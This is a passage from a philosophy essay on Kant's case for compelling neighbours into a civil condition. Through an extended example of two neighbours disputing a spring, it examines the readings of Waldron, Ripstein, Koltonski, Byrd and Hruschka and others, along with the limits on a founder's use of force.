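Ripstein agrees with Waldron that good intentions are not enough, but disagrees about why. In *Authority and Coercion*, he writes that without a state, arbitrary individual force prevails even if people act in good faith. In *Force and Freedom*, he places Waldron in a tradition going back to Locke, in which law settles questions that people tend to quarrel about. Locke thought these questions had definite answers. According to Ripstein, modern members of the tradition sometimes write as if the questions had no answers but somehow required them, so that institutions must supply them. Both Locke and these later writers treat disagreement as a fact about people, and law as the remedy for it.

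Ripstein thinks the difficulty comes from what a right is, since neither neighbour's private judgment can be a law for the other. Kant therefore only has to show that rights are always open to dispute, not that people actually dispute them.

The choice between these grounds matters most where conflict is unlikely. Suppose Anna and Bernd have the same opinion about the spring and have never quarrelled over it. If likely conflict is the ground for compelling him, she has a weak case this year and a better one after a dry winter. Her case would also depend on how strong Bernd is. A frail man of eighty might be free to stay out while his grandson was not. If the ground is conceptual, neither the weather nor Bernd's strength matters. Ripstein allows that calm and intelligent neighbours may avoid a fight because they see how much each stands to lose, but he denies that this gives either of them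 a right.

If the right to compel others varied with risk, somebody would have to estimate the risk, and in the valley that would be Anna. Whether she may force Bernd before a judge would then depend on her private opinion of his temper, when she wants a common judge precisely to replace such opinions. The conceptual account avoids this difficulty, but it permits force against a neighbour with whom nothing may ever go wrong, which many people will find hard to accept. Its defenders can make this slightly easier to accept by letting the risk affect whether compulsion is worthwhile, but not whether it is permissible.

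It is less clear that Waldron himself makes the right to compel depend on risk. Although Step 3 sounds like a prediction, he does not mention how likely a fight is in his 2006 account of how law changes the moral quality of an action, and Klein notes that the war people risk need not be an actual one. In *Coercion and the State*, Varden (2011) even counts both Waldron and Ripstein among readers who think that people cannot achieve justice without a state, however virtuous they are. The two still disagree about why, since Waldron thinks people need law because their honest opinions differ, whereas Ripstein thinks they would need it even if their opinions coincided.

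### Baseball without an umpire

David Enoch has raised an objection that affects both of them. Kantians complain that when Anna enforces her own view of the spring, she gives her judgment an authority that she denies to Bernd's. Enoch replies that this misdescribes her reason. If asked why she is taking half the water, she would say that half of it is hers, not that she believes it is. She is relying on what she takes to be the truth about the spring, so she claims no special standing. Enoch aimed the objection at John Rawls and Gerald Gaus, and Thomas Sinclair later noted that it applies to Kant as well.

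Koltonski (2021), in *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law*, tries to answer Enoch's objection. He first considers a reply that Ripstein's theory makes available. If right is indeterminate, so that nothing fixes the boundary between two properties, whoever enforces a boundary is imposing her own choice. Koltonski doubts that this reply works. In Ripstein's example, the neighbours each believe in good faith that the boundary runs in a certain place. If there is no fact about where it runs, they are wrong to hold beliefs about it. If there is a fact, each is trying to get it right, and Enoch's objection still applies. Besides, people who share Enoch's doubts are unlikely to grant that right is often indeterminate.

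Koltonski's own answer uses an analogy with games. In baseball, players have a right to choose among the legitimate moves. Suppose they also had a right to act on their own judgment of which moves are legitimate. A runner slides into second base and sincerely believes he is saf, while the fielder sincerely believes he tagged him in time. There may well be a correct answer under the rules, but even careful players can miss it. Without an umpire, then, the play has no status that both players are accountable for recognising. If the runner stays on the base, he settles the matter for everybody and denies the fielder the same right to act on his own judgment, even though he was thinking only about the tag and not about himself.

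Anna is in a similar position if she takes half the water by force. Even if she is right that half is hers, Bernd could responsibly disagree, and by acting on her view she decides for them both. Koltonski thinks this violates their innate equality.

One objection to Koltonski's comparison is that ballplayers have agreed to play together, so they already want one ruling for everybody, while Bernd has agreed to nothing. The comparison still works on a Kantian conception of right, because on that conception people who cannot avoid interacting are already in something like a shared game of equal freedom. Enoch need not accept that conception. For readers who do, the comparison makes it unnecessary to predict trouble or to claim that right itself has gaps, because it is enough that the parties could responsibly disagree. The argument does not apply where they could not. For example, nobody could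 responsibly think that Bernd may wrestle a jug out of Anna's hands, so she may hold on to it without an umpire's ruling.

### What Kant told his students in 1784

In his earlier lectures, from 1784, Kant traced the duty to join a civil condition to human failings. The lectures survive in a student transcript called the *Naturrecht Feyerabend* and are among the texts that best support the view that this duty rests on danger.

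In the 1784 passage that Ripstein quotes (27:1381), Kant mentions two failings. People may be ill-disposed toward each other, and they may disagree about what is right. Bernd could point to thirty years of honest barter as evidence that he bears no ill will, but that record would not make him and Anna agree about who owns the water. So even then, danger was only part of Kant's ground, and the other part, disagreement, resembles Waldron's. Still, both are facts about people rather than about rights.

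Mike Gregory, also in the Kant Yearbook, finds a different line of thought in the same lectures, which Kant taught from a textbook by the jurist Gottfried Achenwall. For Achenwall, natural laws express God's will, and God legislates and punishes before there is any state. A person who occupies an ownerless thing therefore binds everyone else at once, and they must respect his judgment that he occupied it rightfully. On this view, Anna would have owned her basin from the day she built it. People form states only because experience has shown that states best serve security and sustenance.

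Gregory argues that Kant could not accept God's will as the foundation of these rights, and that without it only the authority of a civil condition could connect Anna's act to Bernd's duty. If Gregory is right, Kant was already committed in 1784 to much of what he published in 1797. That is hard to reconcile with the remark that people of equal insight and good will could do without a state. Perhaps Kant had not yet seen what his argument implied. In either case, the remark is weak evidence about the *Doctrine of Right*, since Kant takes the opposite view in §44.

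### Everyone presumed bad

B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka nevertheless find an argument from danger in the *Doctrine of Right* itself. In their 2010 commentary, they hold that people in a state of nature already have rights to property and can in principle respect them. On their account, the earth originally belongs to everybody in common, and their common will requires them to divide it. When Anna takes a part of it, the others therefore have a duty to recognise her taking. But she lacks security, because self-interest and ignorance cloud people's view of what is just, and there is no judge to give a final ruling and no power to enforce it.

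Byrd and Hruschka appeal to Kant's Latin maxim that everyone is presumed bad until he gives security to explain why Anna may compel Bernd to enter a legal order. Varden quotes them as calling it a "moral presumption or a prudential rule". The presumption entitles Anna to defend herself in advance. When Bernd enters a legal order, he submits to laws that can coerce him, which gives Anna the security she lacks and ends her right of preventive defence. According to Ripstein, they connect the presumption with the "radical evil" that Kant attributes to human nature in his book on religion, and cite Kant's approval of a related maxim in the 1784 lectures.

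This seems to conflict with the presumption of innocence that Kant includes in innate right, but one presumption may concern past conduct and the other future conduct. A person who has done nothing to affect anyone's rights has no wrong to answer for, but others still have no guarantee about what he will do next. Bernd could therefore be blameless and still owe Anna some security. It is harder to determine whether he must provide it by accepting a common judge.

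Varden thinks Byrd and Hruschka cannot show this. If Anna and Bernd could do each other justice without a state, Bernd is at worst foolish to stay out, and a foolish choice wrongs nobody. Locke arrived at his requirement of consent this way. Byrd and Hruschka accept that justice is possible in the state of nature but deny that consent is necessary, so they depend entirely on the presumption to justify compulsion.

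But the presumption entitles Anna only to strike first if Bernd acts in a threatening way, not to bring him before a court. Varden observes that he might rightly prefer a life in which both of them keep their rights of pre-emptive attack. Byrd and Hruschka could answer that making him join is milder than attacking him. This is not obviously true, because a court's authority over him would last longer than an attack. Bernd could also give Anna security without a court, by handing over his weapons or leaving his best tools with her as a pledge of good behaviour. If these measures made her safe enough, the presumption would no longer justify forcing him to do anything more.

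Varden also discusses Byrd and Hruschka's traffic example. They argue that people need a rule about which side of the road to drive on, because without one they would get in each other's way and nobody would be free. Varden replies that if neither side is correct, the main trouble is that nobody could rightfully force anyone else to keep to the left or the right. If chaos were the only trouble, people could talk it over, or they might have a right to live with a little chaos. This is a good reply to the claim that safety alone justifies public law. Her further question, why there are so many legal systems if private right has one correct specification, is weaker, since some of those systems could be mistaken.

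Her point about courts is stronger. Byrd and Hruschka call the judgments of private reason objective, because all people share the same reason. They call a court's reasons subjective, because public law binds the court and the content of that law is contingent. It is then puzzling why Anna and Bernd should give up their own objective judgments for a court's subjective reasons. A Kantian who follows Ripstein can say that the court has an authority neither neighbour has, but Byrd and Hruschka can say only that it is more likely to keep the peace or get the answer right.

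Kant's text also seems to count against their view. He writes that the law determining what land belongs to whom proceeds only from a will in the civil condition (6:267), which is hard to reconcile with the claim that common ownership of the earth already gives that law its binding force. Varden also takes §44 to exclude any fact about evil as the ground, and the passage is difficult to read otherwise.

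### "By his nature"

At first sight, though, §42 supports Byrd and Hruschka's reading. Kant asks why anyone should wait to suffer a loss before becoming prudent, and immediately afterwards he permits coercion against someone who by his nature threatens others.

In the translation that Klein quotes in the Kant Yearbook, however, this person threatens coercion, which an upright man can do as well as a wicked one. Bernd will take what he honestly believes is his, against Anna's protest if necessary, without any wish to rule over her. Kant also mentions an inclination to lord it over others in the same place, but Anna is supposed to find that inclination in herself, so it does not single out Bernd as the dangerous party. Read together with §44, the phrase "by his nature" is best taken to describe anyone who decides for himself what is right and can act on his decision at another's expense.

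The note at 8:349 in *Toward Perpetual Peace* supports this. The harm Kant describes there is that I have only as much security as a lawless neighbour chooses to leave me. He does not require me to presume that the neighbour is evil, or ask how likely an attack is. Living under shared law removes the harm without changing the neighbour's character.

None of the readings fits the note perfectly. Waldron identifies the right feature of the state of nature, that each party enforces his own sincere judgment, but any suggestion that the wrong depends on a probable collision should be rejected. Koltonski shows how a Kantian can do without it. Ripstein also makes the wrong independent of risk, but he derives the title to compel from claims to external things and contracts, while Kant's note covers anyone who can affect me. So if Bernd's archery threatens Anna on the path and they dispute nothing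 else, she can appeal to the note but not to Ripstein's argument or to §8. Kant supports compulsion more firmly when the parties also dispute a thing or a contract, because his 1795 and 1797 texts agree on those cases.

The readings lead to different verdicts most clearly when a holdout claims that the reason for compelling him has disappeared.

| Reading | Ground of the wrong | What would cancel it |
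|---|---|---|
| Waldron | People who enforce their own honest views of justice collide | A common positive law; on a version that depends on risk, also a lack of likely conflict |
| Ripstein | Without common institutions, nobody can have a conclusive right to an external thing | Entry into a civil condition; good character and agreement do not help |
| Koltonski | A person who acts on a judgment that others may responsibly reject decides for them | A common authority, or a question on which nobody could responsibly disagree |
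| Kant's 1784 lectures | People may intend harm and differ in their insight into right | The same insight and good will in everyone |
| Byrd and Hruschka | Others may presume a person bad until he gives security | Security, which they think he gives by entering a legal order |

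## Can the parties avoid each other?

All of these readings assume that Anna and Bernd will keep living in the same valley. But suppose there is a second spring over the hill that nobody uses, and Bernd would rather move there than answer to a judge. The duty in §42 binds people who cannot avoid living side by side, and Bernd can say that he and Anna can avoid it.

### Joining or leaving

In the note at 8:349, Kant lets Anna demand only that Bernd join her under a common law or leave, and Bernd chooses which. If he leaves, he has met her demand, and she may not bring him back even if she would have preferred to settle the matter in court. If he agrees to submit to a judge, she may not drive him out. She may use force only to prevent him from staying without a common law.

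The *Doctrine of Right* has the same order of priority. The second rule Kant takes from Ulpian forbids wronging anyone, even if a person can obey it only by breaking off all connection with others and avoiding society. The third rule tells people to enter a society in which each can keep what is his, but only under a condition. The old English translation gives this as "if wrong cannot be avoided", while later translators take it to be that one cannot avoid other people's company. The German has only "the latter", which could refer to either. The choice makes little difference, because Kant thinks that people who stay together without a common law are already doing wrong.

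So as long as Bernd can leave, Anna cannot demand outright that he join her in a civil condition. Once he has gone, he no longer keeps her from having secure rights, and forcing him to return would wrong him.

What counts as leaving is less obvious. If Bernd moves over the hill but keeps his orchard and pipes water to it from the old spring, he has not given up anything that Anna disputes. He could instead stay in his house, dig a well and renounce the spring. That might satisfy §8, which concerns people who dispute the ownership of a thing. It would not satisfy Ripstein, because in claiming his house and land Bernd still purports to put Anna under duties that he cannot create alone. Nor would it satisfy the 1795 note if he could still walk over at night and foul her water.

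Bernd may also ask why he should be the one to go. In §13 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:262), Kant says that people have a right to be wherever nature or chance has placed them, and Bernd was born in the valley. Kant does not discuss this difficulty in the note. The best answer is probably that Anna offers terms on which both of them can stay, whereas Bernd offers none. This answer fails if she wants the valley to herself and proposes a judge whom nobody could accept, because she is then evicting him.

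Kant does not say how much hardship leaving may involve before it stops being a real option, but his remarks on visitors help a little. At 8:358 he allows people to turn a stranger away only if this will not destroy him, and Anna surely owes a neighbour at least that much. If the second spring runs dry every August, she cannot tell Bernd to go and live beside it. But this does not help Bernd stay out of a civil condition. If he proves that he has nowhere else to go, he also proves that he and Anna cannot avoid living side by side, which is the condition for compelling him to join.

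Most real cases are less extreme. Leaving might mean giving up an orchard that Bernd has tended for thirty years. Since the choice is his, Anna has to take this loss seriously when she claims to have left him an alternative, but she cannot cite it as a reason for keeping him in the valley if he is willing to accept it.

### A round earth

Kant also gives a reason to think that nobody can keep moving away forever. At 8:358 he remarks that the earth is a sphere, so people cannot scatter over it without limit and must finally put up with living near one another. In §13 he says that on an endless plane, people could spread out so far that they never met, and their existence would not necessarily bring them into community.

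Some of Kant's readers treat unavoidable contact as a permanent fact of human life. Guyer builds it into his definition of right, which refers to embodied persons on a finite surface. Capps and Rivers write that right must become public because human beings cannot avoid influencing each other. If this is true of everyone at all times, the condition in §42 is always met, and Bernd's option of leaving is never really available.

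But the shape of the earth proves only that everyone will have some neighbours, not that Anna must be one of Bernd's. If he leaves the valley and meets other people, he will owe them the same choice between joining and leaving, and in a crowded world he will eventually have to join somebody. The earth's shape therefore rules out living permanently without law, but it does not entitle Anna to compel a man who is on his way to live elsewhere. To compel Bernd, she needs evidence that the two of them cannot avoid each other.

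Kant may have believed something stronger. He says in the same essay that people everywhere on earth now feel a violation of right in any one place (8:360), which would make everyone a neighbour of everyone else to some degree. Yet if he thought that nobody could ever leave, he would have had no reason to offer a lawless neighbour that choice. It seems better to read the condition as a question of fact, with different answers for different pairs of people.

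### When only one side can affect the other

Kant also counts one-sided influence as a state of war, so a person can move further away without leaving another's vicinity in the note's sense. Suppose Bernd moves ten miles into the hills, to the source of the stream that feeds Anna's spring. He could now cut off her water, and she could do nothing to him. She depends more on his restraint than she did when he lived closer.

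Bernd deprives Anna of security, but she cannot deprive him of his, so he cannot use the note to make her join a legal order with him. Kant does not draw this consequence himself. But under Ripstein's argument, Bernd could also demand that Anna accept a common judge if she claims the spring as her own, because she then purports to bind him, even if she is weak. A strong party who wants to compel a weak one must therefore rely on a disputed claim, not on danger.

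### Why this legal order?

Unavoidable contact also helps with a problem for other theories of why people must obey the law. John Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, whether or not they have agreed to. Simmons, the Lockean, objected that such a general duty does not tie a person to any particular state. In a passage quoted in *Political obligation as a moral necessity* (Luo 2018), he asks for moral requirements that bind a person to "one particular political community". If New Zealand and France are both just, a duty to support just institutions gives a New Zealander as much reason to support France as New Zealand.

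Rawls's phrase "apply to them" does not help much, because anybody can draw up rules and claim that they apply to others. Simmons imagines an institute in Montana that distributes benefits to philosophers with perfect fairness and then writes to philosophers elsewhere asking for dues. He thinks they owe it nothing. Bernd could object to Kant's duty in the same way. He could accept that he must live under some just order and still ask why it should be one that includes Anna.

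Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, uses Kant's condition to answer this. He begins with principles that are limited in range, which govern only certain people's claims. In his example, a father with five children and one cake decides that each child should get an equal slice. A child watching over the fence says that this entitles him to a slice too, and the father replies that he meant only his own children. Such a limit can be unfair and needs a justification, which might be that the boy next door has already had cake at home.

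For land and water, Waldron finds the justification in Kant. People come into conflict first with those nearest to them, and these conflicts are the most frequent and dangerous. Nobody can wait until every possible dispute on earth has arisen and then settle them all at once, so neighbours should quickly form a legal order among themselves. Waldron uses "territory" for any area in which people must settle their conflicts to have a stable system for using resources. Such a settlement is provisional, and people have to extend it as they begin to affect others further away.

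A court that administers a principle of this kind makes three demands. Applied to the spring, they are:

1. Take no more than your share of the water.
2. Accept the court's supervision, including its rulings on how much your share is.
3. Do not undermine the court's work.

The first two bind insiders, whose claims the court exists to settle. The third binds everyone, including outsiders.

Waldron's main example of an outsider's duty is the *Rainbow Warrior* affair. In 1985, French agents bombed a ship in Auckland harbour that the environmental group Greenpeace had used to harass French nuclear tests in the Pacific, killing an activist. One can explain why the bombing was wrong without mentioning New Zealand's legal system, so Waldron looks at what happened afterwards. French officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many people believed these officials had urged the agents to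 lie in court. After the agents were convicted, France got Britain and the United States to put economic pressure on New Zealand to release them.

The officials had never consented to New Zealand's laws and had gained little or nothing from them, so neither consent nor fairness explains why it was wrong for them to obstruct its courts. Waldron concludes that everyone everywhere has a duty not to undermine just institutions. Even with this duty, the officials remained outsiders who did not have to pay New Zealand's taxes or let its courts settle their own ordinary disputes.

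Waldron writes about duties and does not ask when others may enforce them, but Kant's account of coercion extends Waldron's distinction to enforcement. If a woman called Clara lives beyond the hill and has no claim to the spring, Anna may stop her from bribing the valley's judge but may not make her submit to him. Bernd would be in Clara's position if he really left. He would no longer have to accept the court's rulings on the spring, but he would still have a duty not to interfere with the court.

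An outsider may also justly complain about being left out. Waldron considers a Bangladeshi who interferes with a rich country's scheme of distribution to bring about one that treats her claims justly too. He doubts that anybody inside the scheme has standing to object. Similarly, if Anna and Bernd's court divides the whole stream between them, people who go thirsty downstream may insist on being let in.

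As for the institute in Montana, Waldron replies that an institution can run its own affairs justly without doing anything that justice requires. Philosophers can refuse to pay because leaving other philosophers without special benefits does nobody an injustice. He then imagines an institute that gives homeless people what they are entitled to, and suggests that others may have to contribute if it is effective and has no rival. Here he goes beyond Kant's condition, since he does not ask whether the contributors and the homeless affect one another.

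*Obey the Just States?*, a set of notes for a Pomona College philosophy course, replies on Simmons's behalf that states make the limited principles they administer. "One person, one vote" covers only citizens, and a state decides who its citizens are. The argument would then be circular, and the state would be in the same position as the institute in Montana. This objection is good for voting but weak for the spring, because Anna and Bernd both needed the water before anybody drew a boundary round them. Many actual borders fall between these two cases. They do not follow any prior pattern of conflict, but once they exist they help determine who deals with whom.

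Luo thinks that Simmons asks for too much in any case. The strong version of Simmons's requirement is that a theory of political obligation must say who is a citizen of which state. On the weak version, the theory must only explain why a particular state's law binds a particular group of people, whatever the reason. Luo accepts only the weak version and argues that Kant meets it in §42, since the people with whom one must enter a rightful condition are the people one lives beside.

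Luo nevertheless wants to replace physical proximity with "juridical" proximity, under which a traveller may be subject to the jurisdiction of both her own state and the one she is visiting. This fits a world that already has states, but it would be of little use to Anna and Bernd, who have no jurisdictions to appeal to and have to establish that they are neighbours in some other way.

### Where does a neighbourhood end?

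Waldron (2011), in *The Principle of Proximity*, later made nearness the basis of political community in general. He argues that people should form a state with those who live near them, especially those they would otherwise be likely to fight. He argues against the idea that a political community should consist only of people who already trust each other or share a culture, language, religion or ethnicity. On his principle, Bernd's different religion and mutual dislike with Anna don't excuse him from joining a state with her, and the prospect of a quarrel makes a common state more urgent, if anything.

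In *Putting proximity in its place*, Huber (2020) objects that nearness is a matter of degree. Bernd lives close to Anna, the next family lives a little further off, and there is no particular farm at which people stop being neighbours. Technology and trade make it even harder to draw a line, because nearly everyone now seems to live side by side with everyone else. Huber concludes that we cannot use proximity to decide how to divide the world into peoples or territories. He would keep it as a standard for how existing states should organise themselves internally, taking their borders as given. A state organised in this way would attach less importance to the difference between insiders and outsiders.

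This is a serious objection to using the principle to draw a map. It is weaker against a claim on one person, since Anna can know that Bernd is her neighbour without knowing where the neighbourhood ends. The difficulty returns with a family five miles down the valley whose cattle drink from the stream only in some years. If Anna decides that they are close enough to compel, she is again settling a disputed question for other people. Koltonski's test suggests that she can have a stronger case where nobody could responsibly deny that the parties affect what each claims.

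### Effects that travel

Robert Goodin goes further than Huber in "Proximity Principle, Adieu", the first chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He argues that nearness mattered only because people who live close together are more likely to interact often, on many matters, deeply and with certainty. There were always exceptions. A person may see her next-door neighbours every day without having anything important to do with them, yet be deeply involved in the lives of her grown children abroad. Goodin thinks that such exceptions are now so common that nearness is no longer a good guide to who interacts in these ways. States even write criminal laws, such as those against counterfeiting their currency, that cover foreigners who have never visited.

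Goodin asks who should have a vote, and he argues from good results. People who affect one another a great deal do better by deciding together, and standing rules take less effort than bargaining over each dispute. These reasons could not show that Bernd wrongs Anna by refusing a judge. The four features can still be evidence of contact, but they measure how much people interact, not whether they could stop.

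For example, Anna may sell wool every week to a merchant in a distant city and depend on him for her income. Once they have settled their debts, either can end the relationship by dealing with someone else. A mill owner thirty miles upriver, who has never heard of Anna, has a dam that can stop her water in summer. He interacts with her far less than the merchant does, but on Kant's criterion he, not the merchant, is her neighbour.

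So contact at a distance can count. In the 1795 note, Kant makes influence the test and provides for law within a state, among states, and among all who affect one another across borders. Waldron also accepts that law can in principle regulate distant conflicts, but thinks people need a state for the dense and varied conflicts that come from living close together. Anna and the mill owner might need only a common authority over the river. It would be hard to justify making him share her courts for marriage and inheritance because of a dam.

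Not every distant effect makes people neighbours. If farmers abroad breed better sheep and the price of wool falls, Anna loses income, but, as in the case of the rare stamp, nobody has touched anything she has a claim to. Whether an effect travels by river, through a market or through AI systems, a claimant has to show that it reaches her body or something she claims as her own, and that she can't escape it just by ending her dealings with the other party.

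Anna has to prove this. Kant says he lists the parts of innate right separately partly so that a person who denies an obligation can appeal to his freedom when the burden of proof is disputed. The mill owner can therefore begin by saying that he owes Anna nothing, and she has to produce the evidence, such as measurements of the river with the gates open and shut. She does not have to prove that he has ever harmed her, because he may have the power to cut her off without ever having used it.

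He can still choose to leave, and he could do so without moving house by taking down the dam. Anna would then have no reason to compel him to join anything, unless he could rebuild the dam in a week.

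## Who may do the compelling?

Even if Anna shows that she and Bernd cannot avoid each other, and that Bernd will neither leave nor accept a judge, she still has to explain why she may be the one to force him. She complains that neither of them can make law for the other, yet if she forces him to go before a judge, she acts on her own opinion and with her own strength. Only an omnilateral will could authorise her, but the valley has no such will until it has public institutions, and it won't have those until somebody brings Bernd under them.

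If nobody may be the first to compel others, the duty to leave the state of nature is a duty of right that no one may enforce. If Anna may do so, one person's will seems able to bind another after all. A solution has to show how Anna can use force without the resulting law being hers.

### What the permission covers

Section 8 permits either party in a dispute over an external thing to compel the other to enter a civil condition, so Bernd may compel Anna as well. Clara, who claims nothing from the spring, does not have this permission. Under the note in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, she would have a title to compel only if Anna or Bernd could affect her. If Clara helps Anna, she presumably acts on Anna's title and under the same limits, though Kant does not mention helpers in either passage.

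Anna's basin was a problem because she claimed to put Bernd under a new duty by building it. She makes no such claim when she forces him to accept a common judge, because §42 already requires him to enter a civil condition with her.

That can't be the whole answer, since under Ripstein's assurance argument, Anna may not enforce even undisputed rights while she remains free to take what is Bernd's. But a common court restrains them both. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein writes that others can force a person only to enter "with them" into a rightful condition, so Anna must enter it with Bernd.

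She still decides for herself that Bernd has refused and that he cannot avoid her. On Koltonski's test, she does not set her judgment above his if nobody could responsibly deny these facts. If somebody could, her case is weaker, and she would do better to let a third person decide those questions as well.

This defense also limits the permission. Anna may bring Bernd to a hearing where someone else will divide the water, but she may not make him sign her own division, however fair, because that would put him under new duties. She can't justify forcing him by saying that any sensible person would have agreed to it. Ripstein holds that a private person has no standing to force others to do what they would agree to, unless they have actually agreed.

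### How an institution can act for everyone

The judge is also a person with opinions, and it is not obvious why her rulings should bind Bernd when Anna's opinions do not. Ripstein answers by distinguishing an act from the power used to perform it. The inventor at the patent office acts alone, but uses a power that public law has conferred in everyone's name. Similarly, officials act for the people as a whole only if the law prescribes their powers. Without such a law, there is no difference between an act of state and what officials do on their own initiative. It may be prudent to obey an executive that no law constrains, but that executive is still only forcing somebody's unilateral choice on others.

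Kant says that the sovereign represents the people. Ripstein takes this to mean that the people can speak and act together only through institutions. Anna therefore does not have to show that an earlier assembly instructed the judge.

On this account, the reason a court exists must differ from the reason its rulings bind, because founding a court raises the same difficulty as the great-grandparents' agreement to divide the valley. Even if Anna and Bernd founded a court by unanimous vote, the vote alone could not bind their grandchildren. If its rulings bind the grandchildren, it must be because of how the court works in the grandchildren's time. In this respect, a court founded by force is no worse off than one founded by agreement.

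But Ripstein also gives the legislature priority, because only a legislative act can empower a judge or an enforcer. The first legislature, however, has no earlier law to empower it. Ripstein could reply that it has authority if its laws pass the test of Kant's original contract, which asks whether free and equal people could give themselves those laws. That is reasonable, but it means Anna cannot give a body authority just by calling it a legislature.

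Some critics think this account gives the people too small a part. Garrath Williams, in *Between Ethics and Right*, argues that because Ripstein holds that only independence from another person's choice matters politically, he treats democracy as an instrument and neglects a public, collective notion of freedom. *Democratic Law in the State of Nature* (2026), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, goes further, arguing that legal rights "either are democratic, or they are not rights at all". It opposes the usual picture, in which people first have unilateral claims, law then makes these binding on everyone, and democracy comes last to stabilise the result. If the post is right, Anna cannot first set up a court to secure her claim to the water and then give Bernd a say in the law some years later.

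*Public Conception of Political Authority* defends a related view without relying on Kant's idea of an omnilateral will. It holds that an institution has legitimate authority when it acts "in our name" and not merely "for us", and that the institution's rules must reflect the citizens' perspective. On this view, reasonable laws, consent and fair procedures are not enough to prevent tyranny. A judge who gave Bernd more water than he has now, but ignored how he sees the matter, would at best be acting for him.

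These views leave founding possible, since Bernd cannot vote in a legislature that does not yet exist, but they imply that Anna should give him a part in making the law as soon as there is a body he can join.

### Beginnings in force

Kant expected legal orders to begin by force. In the first appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:371), he supposes that every individual wants to live under a lawful constitution. He calls this the distributive unity of their wills and says it is not enough. They must also want it as one body, and no single person can bring that about. He concludes that in practice one can count only on force to begin a legal order, and that public right will afterwards rest on this force.

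Kant is describing how legal orders usually begin. He does not say that whoever begins one is entitled to do so, though a conqueror might read this as permission. He is conceding a point to the worldly politician who thinks that principles of right are useless in practice, and he goes on to insist that right must limit politics.

Kant also expects the result to fall far short of the idea of right. He says nobody can assume that a lawgiver who has united a disorderly crowd will let it establish a lawful constitution through its common will. This implies that the founder ought to let the crowd do so, even though Kant doubts that he will.

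Section 8 and the appendix therefore describe different people. The claimant in §8 is entitled to compel others but may be too weak to do so, while the founder in the appendix has the power to compel them but may never have been entitled to use it.

### Limits on the compeller

A founder must submit to the law she imposes on others, because equality, as Kant defines it (8:350), forbids her to bind them without being bound in the same way. Anna must therefore be able to lose her case, and she must give up the option of leaving if she does. Kant mentions societies that are compatible with rights but have no law (6:306), which Ripstein describes as voluntary arrangements from which any member may withdraw if his ends change. If Anna could leave after an unfavourable ruling, she would have forced Bernd into an arrangement of this kind rather than a civil condition.

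One passage seems to exempt her. *Kant's Justification of State Authority and Its Limits* quotes Kant's 1793 essay on theory and practice (8:291), where he says everyone in a state is equally subject to coercion except its head, who alone may exercise it. If Anna made herself head of the valley, nobody could enforce a ruling against her.

The exemption is best understood as belonging to the office, because there cannot be an endless series of enforcers, each with power over the one before. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant says that rank belongs to the office, not the person, and that someone who resigns rejoins the people. Anna has no claim to the office just because she founded it. If she held it while claiming half the spring, she would be above the law in her own dispute. A founder who wants to press a private claim should leave the highest office to somebody else.

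Anna's motives do not matter, because right concerns outward conduct. She may want a court because she expects to win, but she may not write its rules to ensure that she wins. Kant describes external freedom as the authority to obey only laws one could have consented to, and he applies this standard to hereditary nobility. He argues that the general will would never agree to give people rank by birth, since they might have no merit. A rule giving Anna's descendants permanent priority in using the spring would fail for the same reason.

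Other rules are harder to judge. "Whoever builds a basin first draws first" favours Anna, but it is general, and one could defend it as a reward for work. Since she has an interest in the answer, she should leave the question to the legislature and decide only what is needed to set the legislature up. She also may not keep both lawmaking and enforcement in her own hands. Kant calls a government despotic if it executes laws it has made itself (8:352), because the ruler then treats the public will as his private will. Similarly, Capps and Rivers stress that Kant's civil condition has a defined constitutional form, so a founder may not design it however she likes.

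Suppose Bernd fights, and Anna wins. Kant says of states that victory never determines right, and that a peace treaty ends one war but not the state of war (8:355). So if Anna makes Bernd sign an agreement about the water, they have stopped fighting but are still in a state of nature.

An earlier passage (8:347) seems to contradict this, since Kant says there that the outcome of a war, like a divine judgment, decides which side is in the right. But he is explaining why neither side can declare the other an unjust enemy when no court exists to rule on the matter. The outcome settles the quarrel because nothing else can, and it does not replace a court's verdict. Anna's victory may allow a judge to hear the case, but she cannot offer it as evidence that the water is hers.

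### What counts as compulsion, and how much is allowed

In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein argues that coercion, for Kant, is any interference with a person's ability to set and pursue his own ends, though people often understand it as a threat of punishment. One can coerce somebody by taking away his means, by using them for one's own purposes, or by making him pursue ends he doesn't share. *One Community or Many?* finds coercion even in a community of angels. If one angel lends another an object and asks for it back, the law coerces the second to return it, without any threat of punishment. In this broad sense, a summons that Bernd has no right to ignore already compels him.

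Kant says in the main text (8:349) that a person may treat his neighbour as an enemy if he has called on the neighbour to guarantee peace and the neighbour has not done so. Anna must therefore ask for this guarantee before she uses force.

If Bernd refuses, Anna can start by defending what she holds and turning him away from it. A court could then hear the dispute without him, and its officers could open and close the sluices according to its ruling. Neither step requires anyone to lay hands on Bernd. A more severe step would be to take his weapons or keep him under guard until he accepted the court's authority. Conquest is not permitted, because it would put Bernd under Anna's rule, and she may only put both of them under law.

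Kant says very little about the cases in between. Jacobsen (2024), in *Power, Principle, and Progress*, a study of Kant and Nordic criminal law, finds it unclear what follows from the right to force a person into the civil condition, keep him there or bring him back. Jacobsen argues that the state must be strong enough that no group of citizens can control it. It may use its power to keep people in the civil condition only as far as this promotes their external freedom, and must use no more power than is necessary for that purpose. It should also try to reduce its use of force over time.

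Jacobsen is writing about states, but the limit also applies to a founder. Coercion is rightful when it hinders a hindrance to freedom, so once Anna has overcome Bernd's refusal, further force is not rightful because there is nothing left to hinder. This rules out gratuitous force, but it does not cap how much force Anna may use to overcome the refusal. If Bernd resists every mild measure, more force may always seem necessary.

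Anna cannot get around this by citing Kant's remark that there is no duty of right to show moderation toward a wrongful assailant (6:235). That remark concerns self-defence, and Bernd has merely declined to join. Kant's rules for war are a better guide, although he wrote them for states. At 8:346 he forbids using assassins and poisoners or breaching a surrender, because such acts would destroy the trust needed for a later peace. He also rules out wars of punishment, since neither side is the other's superior. By the same reasoning, Anna may not poison Bernd's well or punish him for refusing to join.

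None of these passages settles whether she may kill Bernd if nothing less works. A defender of the permission should be reluctant to say she may, since the force is supposed to secure his rights as well as hers, and he cannot benefit from a court if he is dead.

### The self-appointed founder

Any strong party might seem able to exploit this argument. Suppose Anna hires twenty armed men, appoints her cousin as judge and announces that the valley is now in a civil condition. She can cite §8 to justify her right to compel others, and the appendix to justify her use of force.

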